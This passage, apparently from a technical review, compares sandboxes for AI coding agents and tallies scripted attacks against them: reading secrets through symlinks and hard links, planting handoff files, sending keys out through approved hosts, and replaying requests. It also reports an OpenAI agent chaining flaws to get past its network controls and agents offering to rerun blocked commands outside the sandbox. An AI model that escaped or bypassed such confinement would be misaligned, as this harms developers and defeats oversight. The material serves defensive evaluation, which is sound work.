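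The south boundary is the stronger one. Typing `sk` in a project folder starts a temporary virtual machine with a small Linux kernel and only that folder mounted. If Claude needs another file, it runs a command inside the sandbox, and the developer approves the transfer in a window on the Mac. Claude's login stays in the macOS Keychain, and a proxy on the Mac adds it to requests. SideKernel forwards any port that a program opens in the sandbox to save the developer effort. A malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service on the Mac, a risk that Prasakis accepts.

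Developers can save a sandbox with its tools installed and start later ones from that saved state. This avoids repeating the setup, but it weakens a benefit of temporary machines, which is that each one starts clean. If the sandbox contains malware when the developer saves it, every sandbox started from that state will contain the malware too.

The north boundary is a single switch that blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API. It has no list of other permitted hosts, so a developer who needs npm has to open the whole internet. Claude Cowork leaked files through the same API host, so even this exception is safe only if the proxy also rejects requests that carry someone else's key.

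Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other local microVM sandboxes using 23 tests that check for features such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart.

| Sandbox | Files (9 tests) | Network (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
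| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker's product and SideKernel tied, but they did well on different tests, which matters for credential theft. Docker's product passed all five network tests, including the one for allowlists, while SideKernel gained its points on files and clipboards. Every product failed one file test, and that failure is a nuisance in daily work. When the developer edits a file on the Mac, programs in the sandbox get no notification, so a test runner that waits for changes may not start.

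None of the 23 tests is an attack. They came from the same complaints that guided SideKernel's design, and its developer ran and scored them alone, as Prasakis acknowledges. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security, so the case for its safety rests on the general strength of virtual machines. The paper also has no speed measurements.

### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's system, Tracekit Box, is designed more to control what leaves the machine. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The only way out is a direct channel to a control program on the host, which handles commands, connections, secrets, model calls and the finished work.

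When the agent's task is to fix a test, for example, the control program copies the project into the microVM without the `.git` folder or files that usually hold credentials, such as `.env` and `.npmrc`. Before the control program starts a command or opens a connection, it sends a request to a signer, a separate program that the agent can't reach. The signer checks the request against its rules and records the decision with a digital signature. A connection to an unlisted server then waits up to two minutes for a person at the workstation to approve it. If the signer stops responding, the control program refuses all commands and connections.

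The agent's edits come back as a patch, which the developer can read before applying. The signer decides on every file before the control program writes any. Files that run automatically, such as GitHub workflows and Visual Studio Code tasks, need an extra flag. This covers many of the handoff files that a mounted folder would expose. But Ghosh's list of these files omits `package.json` and Claude Code's project settings, so the developer still has to read the patch.

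At the end, the developer can export the record and check it offline. Each entry depends on the one before it, so the developer can detect later changes. The published demonstration contains 102 records. The signer's default rules flagged all 39 connections but allowed them. A warning on every connection doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on 26 October 2026. In one, the signer refused a command that would have shut it down. In others, the control program blocked a cloud-metadata address and stopped a secret's placeholder from leaving in the wrong part of a request. The run took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM. Each check tried one prepared example, and Ghosh says no study has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape. Ghosh also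 did not measure how much the signer slows ordinary work.

The record is also incomplete. If the agent starts a script that runs a hundred commands, the record contains only one decision for the script and anything that crossed the boundary afterwards. In every reported run, the signer used the same account as the control program, so another program in that account could have forged an entry, although the agent couldn't have. If the signer ran under its own account, only an administrator or someone who controlled that account could forge entries.

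Tracekit Box doesn't yet use Firecracker's jailer, an extra sandbox around the virtual machine monitor that would limit an attacker who broke into the monitor. Tracekit Box also needs Linux, so a Mac user has to run it inside another virtual machine.

### Why Claude Cowork's agent moved out of its virtual machine

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because its users are mostly office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. The first version ran everything, including the agent loop, inside the virtual machine, which could access only two folders on the computer: the one the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder.

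Anthropic saw a particular strength in this design because Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no program outside the sandbox that could make an exception in response to hostile text or a tired user.

When Cowork's agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork didn't work if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host but kept the code that Claude runs in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes had to communicate with programs on the host.

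Anthropic says moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and hosts that Claude's code can reach. That is reasonable for a malicious package, which runs inside the virtual machine. It is less clear for prompt injection, because the program that acts on the model's replies now has the host's access, and users depend on it to send every command to the right place. Anthropic makes a larger concession with MCP servers, which it treats like any other software a user installs, leaving administrators to decide which ones to allow.

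Cowork lets users mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would keep an agent from deleting too much when it cleans up, although the agent could presumably still overwrite files. Anthropic also found that the program has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link in a permitted folder can lead outside it.

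Companies also objected that their endpoint-security software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack, couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. If a package like ChainDrop ran there, the security team would miss the script starting a background process and searching for keys, which they might have caught on the host. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic concedes that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. Any local virtual machine has this problem unless the company installs monitoring inside it, and malware with full control of the virtual machine could switch that monitoring off. A proxy on the host can still record the virtual machine's network connections.

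### Is a shared kernel still an adequate boundary?

Escaping a container usually requires a flaw in the host's kernel. To escape a microVM, an attacker must first break the hardware-enforced separation, according to guidance from the University of Cambridge. This difference mattered less when kernel flaws were rare and hard to find.

Linux kernel flaws are now much cheaper to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which AI agents found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw, using a model that OpenAI hasn't released. Other AI systems have found similar flaws. One flaw, called Copy Fail, took about an hour and a single prompt to find, according to the security company Bugcrowd. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux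 Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) reports another that also let attackers escape from containers.

Models can also carry out long attacks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the institute's tests on a simulated company network with no planted way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

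Defenders get these discoveries too. Linux releases used to fix around 500 recorded flaws each and now fix nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). This should make an updated computer safer in time, but attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so a workstation that is months behind on updates is less safe than before.

A flaw that gives an ordinary user full control doesn't always work from inside a sandbox. Copy Fail depended on a kernel feature that few programs use and that a seccomp filter can block. Bugcrowd treated systems that already blocked the feature as a much lower priority. The 15-year-old flaw is harder to block because it was in code that programs use constantly to coordinate their work.

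gVisor and Firecracker protected their hosts from Copy Fail, but virtual machines have failed as well. In October 2026 a researcher found a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that let a program in a Firecracker microVM read memory from the host. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researcher, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed this on live sandboxes at the cloud company Vercel, and took over a host only in the lab. Vercel said nobody had read a customer's files or secrets. The attack used specially made network packets, so a microVM with no network card, such as Ghosh's, probably wouldn't have been exposed.

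An agent may be able to escape through the network without attacking the virtual machine. Vercel warns that one overlooked network path is enough. Prasakis cites a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent used a chain of flaws to get past its network controls and reached the internet, then the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Similarly, Anthropic found that its hypervisor and gVisor held up but the proxy it had written itself failed.

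Nearly all of this evidence concerns Linux. Prasakis says a microVM on a Mac may or may not be safer than Seatbelt, depending on the threat model. Seatbelt shares the macOS kernel but enforces a detailed policy.

For everyday work on a developer's own projects, a shared kernel is adequate if the computer gets updates within days and the sandbox hides the home directory. On most workstations, malware such as ChainDrop can open the key files directly, so it doesn't exploit kernel flaws. A microVM with the home directory mounted would protect those keys less well than a strict bubblewrap policy.

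A separate kernel is much easier to justify when the code is likely to be hostile, such as when an agent inspects a suspicious package, or when the agent runs unattended for hours. It will also become easier to justify as sandboxes become common and attackers have to get through them. A price of $1,280 per flaw is unlikely to stop the operators of a worm like ChainDrop.

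## How much does a sandbox stop in tests, and what gets past it?

In October 2026, Commey ran the same 74 scripted attacks against several defenses on a Mac. All 74 succeeded with no defense, and 56 succeeded against an allowlist combined with the kind of command sandbox that coding agents use today. Those 56 include attacks that command sandboxes aren't designed to stop. Commey's own system, which is much stricter, let two attacks succeed and held another 14 for a person to decide.

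### How the test worked

Commey gave the attacking agent a small Python project with a `.env` file that held a database password and an access key. An SSH key and a shell startup file were outside the project, and a second agent had its own workspace on the same machine. Each secret was a unique string, and local test servers logged every request. After each attack, a program looked for proof of success, such as the secret in a server's log or a changed file outside the workspace. This is more reliable than trusting a sandbox's report that it refused a request.

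The tests used scripts instead of a language model to send the requests that a hijacked agent would send. The results therefore show how much damage such an agent could do after a successful prompt injection, but not how often injections succeed.

The first defense, a tool allowlist, accepted only relative paths and the Git commands and hosts on its list, and never prompted a person for approval. The second added a command sandbox. Programs that the agent started could read any file, but they could write only in the workspace and a temporary directory, and couldn't use the network. The agent's own process remained outside the sandbox. The last column of the table shows Commey's system, in which a separate program called a broker decides on every request.

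| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5 held) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2 held) |
| Planting handoff files | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5 held) |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1 held) |
| Forging or replaying requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
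| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Acting directly from the agent's process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1 held) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14 held) |

### What the 56 successes mean

The command sandbox stopped none of the 21 attacks in the last three rows, but most of those results were certain in advance. In a replay attack, for example, the attacker copies a signed request and sends it again. A setup without signed requests can't detect the copy, and a setup without approvals can't stop someone from using an approval twice. Of the other 53 attacks, 35 succeeded against the command sandbox.

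The allowlist alone let 45 of those 53 succeed, and adding the sandbox stopped ten more. All ten needed a program to affect something outside the sandbox. Some tried to write outside the workspace, open a connection or contact a privileged local service. Half of the ten hid a command in the project's Git settings or hooks. Those commands still ran but couldn't change anything outside the workspace, so Commey counted the attacks as blocked.

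The 35 successes fall into a few groups:

- 14 read a secret.
- Eight planted a handoff file, which an editor, Git or another agent would later act on.
- Eight misused the agent's access to the web, mostly by sending a key to an approved server.
- Three changed the project's repository without review, for example by adding an automated workflow.
- Two wrote outside the workspace through links in the project.

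Nine of the 14 reads opened the same `.env` file by different routes. All nine test the same gap in a sandbox that lets programs read everything. Commey could have written thirty variations and made the sandbox look much worse without finding any new danger. The list of gaps is therefore more useful to a defender than the percentage.

Commey also counts an attack as successful if it reads a secret, even if the secret never leaves the machine. A malicious library running alone in this sandbox couldn't send an SSH key directly to the attacker's server, but it could plant a handoff file in the workspace and finish the theft when that file ran outside the sandbox.

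### What other tests found

*Aegis OS* reports a similar test of 80 attacks, run on both macOS and Linux. On both systems, 68 attacks succeeded against a sandbox based on those in Claude Code and Codex when commands had unrestricted network access, and 48 succeeded when commands had no network access.

Many of these attacks did not involve credential theft. Some deleted the project's source code or overwrote another agent's edits, and a sandbox can't prevent that if it lets the agent edit the project. Four of the eight categories are closer to credential theft: reading credential files, sending secrets out, planting files that run later, and misusing a token. In those categories, 28 of 40 attacks succeeded with network access and 8 succeeded without it. Of the 8 successful attacks without network access, four read credential files and four planted build files.

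Cutting off the network therefore made a large difference. A sandbox proxy with a short allowlist should fall between the two results, but the test didn't include one.

According to the description of that test, the sandbox stopped six of the ten attempts to read credentials by blocking `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.gnupg`. Those folders contain only three of the ten files in the test, so the sandbox must have blocked more than the description lists. Claude Code and Codex both let commands read these three folders by default on macOS and Linux, so a developer who hasn't changed the settings has less protection than the test suggests.

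These two studies tested imitations of the products' sandboxes. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the real Codex sandbox on Linux. In read-only mode, none of 116 hostile commands made a lasting change to the monitored files. In the mode that allows writing in the workspace, the sandbox protected all eight Git files tested and stopped 968 hostile commands from changing files outside the workspace. This is good evidence that the kernel enforces the write limits. Li didn't test whether commands could read secrets, so the results don't measure protection against credential theft.

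Li found a serious problem in how Codex decides when to use the sandbox. If a user's rule allowed a command, Codex could run it with no sandbox, even when the user had selected read-only mode. Li reported this and other flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and withheld details of those still unpatched.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's operations in the Linux kernel and explains each refusal to the agent. Across 361 tasks, the system prevented 74% of the unsafe behavior that occurred without it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that none of the four agents tested withstood every attack. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, was vulnerable to every tested attack that a sandbox should address.

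### How Commey's broker works

Commey argues that many attacks on coding agents work because a program checks a name, such as a file path or the text of a command, but the name leads to something the check didn't consider. Commey calls what the name leads to the object. The broker is designed to find the object first, decide whether the agent may use it, and then make sure that nothing has replaced it.

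The agent runs in a strict sandbox of its own. It can load its own program, read its signing key and connect to the broker, but it can't open the project's files, start programs or use the network. Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is really a link to `.env`:

1. The broker checks the request's signature and confirms that it isn't a copy of an earlier request.
2. It follows the link and finds that the request is for `.env`.
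3. It applies its rules to `.env`. The default rules require approval for files that are likely to hold credentials.
4. It shows the developer a request to read `.env`, not `config.txt`.
5. If the developer approves, the broker repeats the lookup, checks that it still leads to the same file, and then reads it.
6. It records the decision and the result in a signed log.

When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in another sandbox and generates that sandbox's rules from the same policy. The program can't use the network or start other programs. It also can't ask for approval, so the sandbox blocks any action that needs approval.

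### Secrets that programs can read

The fix for readable secrets is to hide them from every program in the sandbox. A rule in the agent program isn't enough, because a script can open the file directly. When Commey removed the file rules from the program sandbox but kept them in the broker, seven more attacks succeeded.

Hiding the whole home directory is safer than blocking a list of credential locations within it. The Linux and macOS versions of *Aegis OS* both stopped all ten attempts to read credentials. The Linux version hides the home directory, so it protected a key in an unusual folder called `custom_vault` without a rule for that folder. The macOS version blocks a list of locations that includes `custom_vault`, so its result doesn't show that it would protect a key in an unlisted folder.

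*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the developer for approval when a program tries to open a sensitive file. Its filesystem, YoloFS, sits between the agent's commands and the disk. If a dependency's build script tries to read an SSH key, YoloFS pauses the read and shows the developer the file's path. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the build command.

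Blocking access to the home directory doesn't protect secrets inside the project, such as those in `.env`. They need their own rule, which must also cover any other names the file has.

### An agent process outside the sandbox

Commey also tested the broker without the sandbox around the agent. All ten direct attacks succeeded, because the agent's process could read the SSH key, open its own connections and edit the broker's record of approvals. With the sandbox, none succeeded. The sandbox adds about 5 ms when the agent starts.

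These ten attacks assume that the attacker controls the agent program. A prompt injection usually gives an attacker less control, because the model can only ask for tools that the program offers. A flaw in the program or a malicious add-on could give the attacker more. For example, a malicious local MCP server in Claude Code could read the developer's keys without the model's help. Direct attacks therefore overstate the danger from prompt injection but are a realistic test for malicious add-ons.

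The fix is to confine the whole agent and its helpers, which some sandboxes aren't designed to do. Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, blocks most of the home directory and adds only about 5 ms to each command, but it treats the agent program that uses it as trusted.

### A checked name that leads to a different file

A link with a harmless name can point to a secret. Another program can also replace a folder with a link after a file name is checked but before the file is opened, so that the name leads to a different file. Commey's broker resolves the name before deciding whether to allow access, and refuses to follow links when it later opens the file.

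A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, is harder to handle. The macOS sandbox checks names, so it doesn't recognize a protected file under its second name. The broker therefore refuses to start any program while the workspace contains a hard link. Harmless hard links also trigger this refusal, including some that Git creates when it clones a repository on the same disk.

Commands have the same problem, because a program that normally only displays information may have options that write a file or start another program. Li tested the command checks of eight coding agents with 55 cases of this kind. Every check approved at least nine of them, and the worst one approved 47. Li's fix, ShellPlan, interprets the command once, checks each program's options against a list of safe ones, and runs exactly what it checked. It refused all 4,174 attacks in Li's tests.

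After a developer approves a request to read a harmless file, the agent might replace that file with a link to a secret before using the approval. Commey's broker ties each approval to the file it found, lets the agent use the approval once, and cancels it after ten minutes. For a Git commit, the broker also checks that the agent hasn't added anything since the approval.

A broker like this is hard to get right. Commey found eight flaws in it while building it, and seven were the kind of mistake about names and objects that it was meant to prevent. For instance, an early version accepted an approval after the link behind it had changed. Commey fixed all eight but kept finding new ways to disguise a file while adding attacks to the test.

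### Files that other programs run later

All eight handoff attacks succeeded against the command sandbox. Each one left an attacker's command in an editor task, agent settings, a Git repository or a Python environment. The sandbox allowed this by design because each file was in the workspace.

Commey's imitation sandbox protected no settings files, but Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all keep some of them read-only, so the result of eight out of eight is probably too pessimistic for those products. *Aegis OS* tested a closer imitation that protected Git's files and some other settings. It stopped six of ten planted files. The four that got through were build files, including `package.json` and `Makefile`.

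Commey's fix is a set of rules for files that other programs are known to run. They match the file that makes a folder dangerous, whatever the folder is called. With them, the broker blocked three of the eight attacks and held the other five for review.

The other approach is to let the agent work on a copy. *Aegis OS* gives each agent its own copy of the project and changes the original only when the agent submits its work. The developer can allow ordinary submissions in advance, but a person must still approve any change to a hook, an automated workflow or a listed build file. In the test, all ten planted files triggered that check. YoloFS also keeps every change separate from the real files until the developer accepts it.

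Neither approach can recognize every dangerous file. *Aegis OS* acknowledges that an attacker could hide malicious code in an ordinary source file, and suggests reviewing the changes or running the build inside the sandbox too.

### Ten real incidents

The 74 attacks include replays of ten weaknesses that security researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. Commey copied how each incident worked but didn't run the replays against the affected products.

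| Weakness | Affected agents | Command sandbox | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options that make a read-only command write files or run code | Claude Code | Stopped | Stopped |
| A similar option that changes Git's settings | Codex | Succeeded | Stopped |
| A nested folder that Git accepts as a repository | GitHub Copilot CLI | Stopped | Held |
| Commands hidden in a repository's Git settings | Seven agents | Stopped | Stopped |
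| A Git repository in a folder with an unexpected name | Cursor | Succeeded | Stopped |
| A replaced Python program in a virtual environment | Cursor | Succeeded | Stopped |
| An editor task that runs when a folder opens | Google Antigravity | Succeeded | Held |
| A hook in an agent's project settings | Cursor | Succeeded | Held |
| Access to a privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Stopped | Stopped |
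| A project file that is a link to a file elsewhere | Six assistants | Succeeded | Stopped |

The allowlist stopped none of the ten attacks. The command sandbox stopped four, in which malicious code ran inside it and needed to affect something outside. The other six got past it by leaving a file in the workspace or writing through a link.

Researchers mostly publish the attacks that got past a product's defenses, not the many that failed. Any collection of published attacks therefore makes sandboxes look worse than they are, so four out of ten isn't an estimate of how many real attacks a sandbox would stop.

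The local-service incident shows an error in the other direction, where Commey's imitation command sandbox was stricter than the real products. It blocked the attack because programs inside it couldn't open any connections, including local ones. The researchers who disclosed the incident had used a local connection to escape the real sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

### How much the broker's result proves

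The two attacks that succeeded against the broker sent an access key to an approved server, one by encoding the key and the other by splitting it in half. The broker searches outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, and Commey included these attacks to show the limit of that search.

The 14 held requests matter more, because their outcome depends on a person. In the test, nobody answered them, so none succeeded. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If developers did no better, they would approve about 12 of the 14, and the number of attacks that got past the broker would rise from two to 14. They might well do better, since the broker shows the real file behind each request, but Commey didn't test this. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, more than removing any other single defense.

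Commey alone designed the broker, wrote the attacks and judged the results, so the attacks are likely to suit the defense, even if unintentionally. *Aegis OS* has the same weakness. Its system stopped all 80 attacks, but its author wrote each category of attack to test a particular part of the system. On Linux, some early tests passed only because a setup error hid every workspace from the sandboxed commands. The author found and fixed the error. Commey has published the code, attacks and raw results, so anyone with a suitable Mac can repeat the test or add attacks.

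Commey's attack scripts also stop after a refusal, whereas a capable model might look for another route. The test used one small Python project on one Mac and didn't check for flaws in the macOS sandbox itself. The broker has no Linux version, and Commey expects one to be harder to build because Landlock can't make exceptions inside a folder.

### What tighter confinement costs

The added delay is small. An empty request to Commey's broker took a median of 4.0 ms, mostly to save a record to disk so that nobody could replay the request after a restart. Running a program took 8.5 to 18.4 ms longer with the system. A developer who waits seconds for each reply from a model wouldn't notice, but a task that starts thousands of programs would slow down.

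The system's larger drawback is the work it prevents. The broker completed 43 of 46 single operations. The three failures were creating a Python virtual environment, starting one program from another, and reading a protected settings file from a script. It completed only four of seven longer workflows, while the command sandbox completed all seven. One workflow failed because it used a Git option that commits every changed file at once. The broker refuses that option because the files could change after a person has approved the commit.

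Many projects would fare worse than this small Python one, because npm and most build tools need to start other programs, which the sandbox bans. Commey calls the ban blunt but keeps it because macOS has no simple way to guarantee that everything a program started has ended. Linux control groups provide that guarantee, so a Linux version could be less restrictive.

The broker also prompted for approval eight times in 46 operations, about once in six. Commey chose operations that would test the rules, so ordinary work might produce fewer prompts.

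Li tested how ShellPlan affects real models' ability to complete harmless tasks. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 tasks with it and 93 without it. Most of the drop came from smaller models. The six most capable models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks, which suggests that a good model can usually find a way to write a command that ShellPlan accepts.

Developers may remove the sandbox because of this kind of drawback. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that a poorly fitting sandbox had contributed to 41 of them. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds, and the agent program then offered to run the command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off. Others kept it on and still lost files or secrets that it left accessible. People report unusual failures more often than routine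 success, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

YoloFS was much less disruptive. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and needed less input from the user. In another 11 tasks, a command secretly damaged files. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject. YoloFS lets programs start other programs, so its results suggest that much of the disruption in Commey's test came from banning this rather than from controlling file access. YoloFS doesn't limit network access and can't undo the reading of a secret, so a developer would still need a proxy to control where programs can send secrets.

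## What should a developer or an organisation set up?

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a calendar to a web project in `~/code/shop`. The agent picks a package from npm and runs `npm install`. The package has a malicious install script, and the developer's npm version is old enough to run it automatically. The script looks for an SSH key in `~/.ssh`, an AWS key in `~/.aws/credentials` and a GitHub token in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. It then tries to send all three to the attacker's server and add a line to `~/.zshrc` that runs its code whenever the developer opens a terminal.

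### One script, four setups

In the table below, the default sandbox is Claude Code's command sandbox with no settings changed. In the stricter sandbox, the developer has hidden the home directory, masked the GitHub token and fixed the list of permitted hosts. The virtual machine holds the whole agent and the project folder, but nothing else from the workstation. "D" marks a result that follows from the product's documentation, and "I" marks an inference.

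| What the script tries | No sandbox | Default sandbox | Stricter sandbox | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | Works (D) | Works (D) | Blocked (D) | No key there (D) |
| Read the AWS key | Works (D) | Works (D) | Blocked (D) | No key there (D) |
| Read the GitHub token | Works (I) | Works (D) | Gets a placeholder (D) | No token there (I) |
| Contact the attacker's server | Works (D) | Waits for approval (D) | Refused (D) | Depends on the machine's network rules (I) |
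| Change the workstation's `~/.zshrc` | Works (D) | Blocked (D) | Blocked (D) | Blocked (D) |

The first three columns rest mostly on Claude Code's current documentation. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older edition of the same guide, states outright that sandboxed commands can't change startup files such as `~/.bashrc`. The last column rests on Docker's *Isolation layers*, which states that a microVM can't access the host's files outside its defined boundaries. The microVM's lack of a GitHub token is an inference, because a new machine starts with its own environment variables and has the token only if somebody passes it in.

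The weakest result in the default sandbox is "waits for approval", because the script has already read all three secrets by then and one careless click exposes them all. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the connection fails at once, and the classifier decides whether Claude may rerun the command with that host allowed.

The stricter sandbox and the virtual machine protect about equally well against this script. With either one, the script can still read the project, including any `.env` file in it, and can plant a handoff file there unless a rule protects that file. The virtual machine also confines the agent's file tools and add-ons, which the command sandbox doesn't. But the agent's login may have to be inside the virtual machine, unless a proxy supplies it from outside.

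A developer can check most of these results with harmless commands. Claude should fail when asked to create a file in the home directory, list `~/.ssh` or fetch a page from an unlisted host, and printing `GH_TOKEN` should show a placeholder. If Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the developer should decline, because the retry wouldn't test the sandbox. For Codex, the `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's limits, and on macOS it can also log what the sandbox denied.

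### What to do first

The table starts with the script already running. The easiest protection is a current version of npm or pnpm, which wouldn't have run the script without approval. The steps below are ordered by how many rows of the table each one changes, weighed against a rough estimate of the work it takes.

| Step | Effect on the example | Effort | Does it help if the developer runs the install? |
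|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Update the package manager and set a waiting period | The script probably never runs | Minutes, then occasional approvals | Yes |
| 2. Cancel unused credentials and shorten the life of the rest | The script finds less | An hour or two | Yes |
| 3. Turn on the sandbox, without retries outside it | `~/.zshrc` is safe, and sending needs approval | Minutes, but some tools fail | No |
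| 4. Hide the home directory | The SSH and AWS keys are out of reach | One setting, but more tools fail | No |
| 5. Remove tokens from the environment, or mask them | The GitHub token is out of reach | One entry per token to remove it, more to mask it | No |
| 6. Fix the list of hosts | Nobody can approve the attacker's server by mistake | Longer, because the developer has to learn which hosts the project needs | No |
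| 7. Use a virtual machine | The keys aren't there to steal | The most setup | Yes, if the install runs inside it |

For step 3, the easiest way to turn on the sandbox in Claude Code is the `/sandbox` command, but it saves the choice for the current project only. A developer who wants the sandbox in every project has to set `sandbox.enabled` in the user settings file. The sandbox works on a Mac without installing anything else, but Linux needs two small packages.

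Hiding the home directory comes before fixing the host list because it still works after somebody approves the wrong host. It also protects against theft through an approved host, which a host list can't stop. With the first five steps done, the script in the example would get none of the three secrets even if it ran.

Steps 3 to 6 don't protect a developer who runs `npm install` in an ordinary terminal. This is a large gap because many developers install packages both through an agent and by hand. One remedy is to run the command through Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which can wrap any command, not just Claude Code's. `codex sandbox` can do the same for a test suite, but it blocks network access by default, so an installation couldn't download anything.

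Step 7 is worth doing first if a developer regularly opens unfamiliar projects, but it can wait if they work on the same few repositories all year.

### What a company has to enforce

A developer in a hurry can undo most of these steps, and so can a project's settings file. Claude Code and Codex therefore both accept settings that an administrator deploys and that developers can't override. For Claude Code, the minimum is short:

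```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last two settings make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox and block retries outside it. When an administrator blocks retries, Claude Code also ignores anything in a repository's settings that would loosen the sandbox. Ignoring those settings requires version 2.1.285 or later, so a company should check which versions its developers have. The administrator has to supply the exceptions that approved tools need, because projects no longer can.

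These settings prevent Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. Anthropic suggests either sending the settings only to Mac and Linux machines or moving Windows developers to WSL2. The first option leaves the Windows machines without a sandbox, so it only makes sense as a stopgap.

The host list needs a separate setting to restrict it, because a project can normally add hosts. With `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, Claude Code allows only the hosts the administrator listed and blocks all others without asking. A similar setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, stops developers from adding exceptions to the file-reading rules.

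A company cannot similarly lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, or the list of extra folders that commands can write to. A developer can still add `npm *` to the list of unsandboxed commands in their own settings, which would give every install script full access. Developers can also use the `!` prompt, which usually bypasses the sandbox. Central settings therefore protect well against a hostile repository and against forgetfulness, but poorly against a developer determined to get around them, so a company should also manage the package manager's settings or put a package mirror between its developers and the public registry.

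For Codex, an administrator can list the permitted sandbox modes in a requirements file and leave out the mode with full access.

Logs matter because none of these rules stops every attack. Codex can send records of its activity to a company's log server, including approval decisions and command results, but this is off by default. Even when it is on, the records leave out the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it. Prompts help explain why the agent did something, but they can contain source code and passwords. The recorded results include part of each command's output, so if a command prints a key, the log may contain a copy. The company therefore has to protect the logs as carefully as the credentials, and should store them off the workstation because malware there could alter them.

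### Where NVIDIA and OpenAI differ

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, divides its advice into mandatory and recommended controls. The mandatory controls block network access to arbitrary sites, writing outside the workspace, and writing to agent configuration files wherever they are. The team recommends but does not require hiding files outside the workspace, keeping secrets from the agent, and giving the agent a separate kernel.

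That ranking fits the red team's main worry, a prompt injection that gives an attacker lasting control of the machine, but it is less suited to credential theft. Claude Code's default sandbox nearly meets all three mandatory controls, but the script in the example could still read every key.

In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff use Codex. The company agrees with NVIDIA on the main points: commands run in a sandbox and can contact expected hosts, someone has to approve unfamiliar hosts, and administrators set rules that users can't change. The two companies differ mostly on exceptions.

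NVIDIA wants a person to approve every action that breaks the sandbox's rules, each time it happens. OpenAI lets its staff approve a type of action for the rest of a session. It also uses Auto-review, a second agent that approves low-risk requests, and high-risk ones that the user has clearly authorized. According to OpenAI's documentation, the action doesn't run if Auto-review fails or takes too long.

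NVIDIA's rule is safer for any single request that the person reads. Since Anthropic's paid testers refused so few dangerous commands, the rule probably works only where exceptions are rare. A company whose developers see thirty requests a day would do better to fix its sandbox rules first and use an automatic reviewer in the meantime.

OpenAI also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Its published example covers viewing GitHub pull requests and inspecting a Kubernetes cluster with `kubectl get`. If the developer's account can read secrets stored in the cluster, `kubectl get` can also display them, and the output would go to the model. OpenAI's full rules may well exclude this, but the short example shows how hard it is to write a rule that permits only harmless uses of a command. NVIDIA would keep everything in the sandbox, including hooks and local MCP servers.

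NVIDIA limits writing to the active project, while OpenAI's example makes all of `~/development` writable, so a malicious package in one project could alter the build files of every other project there. Codex's documentation describes protection for a `.git` folder directly inside a writable folder, which suggests that the other projects' `.git` folders may be unprotected.

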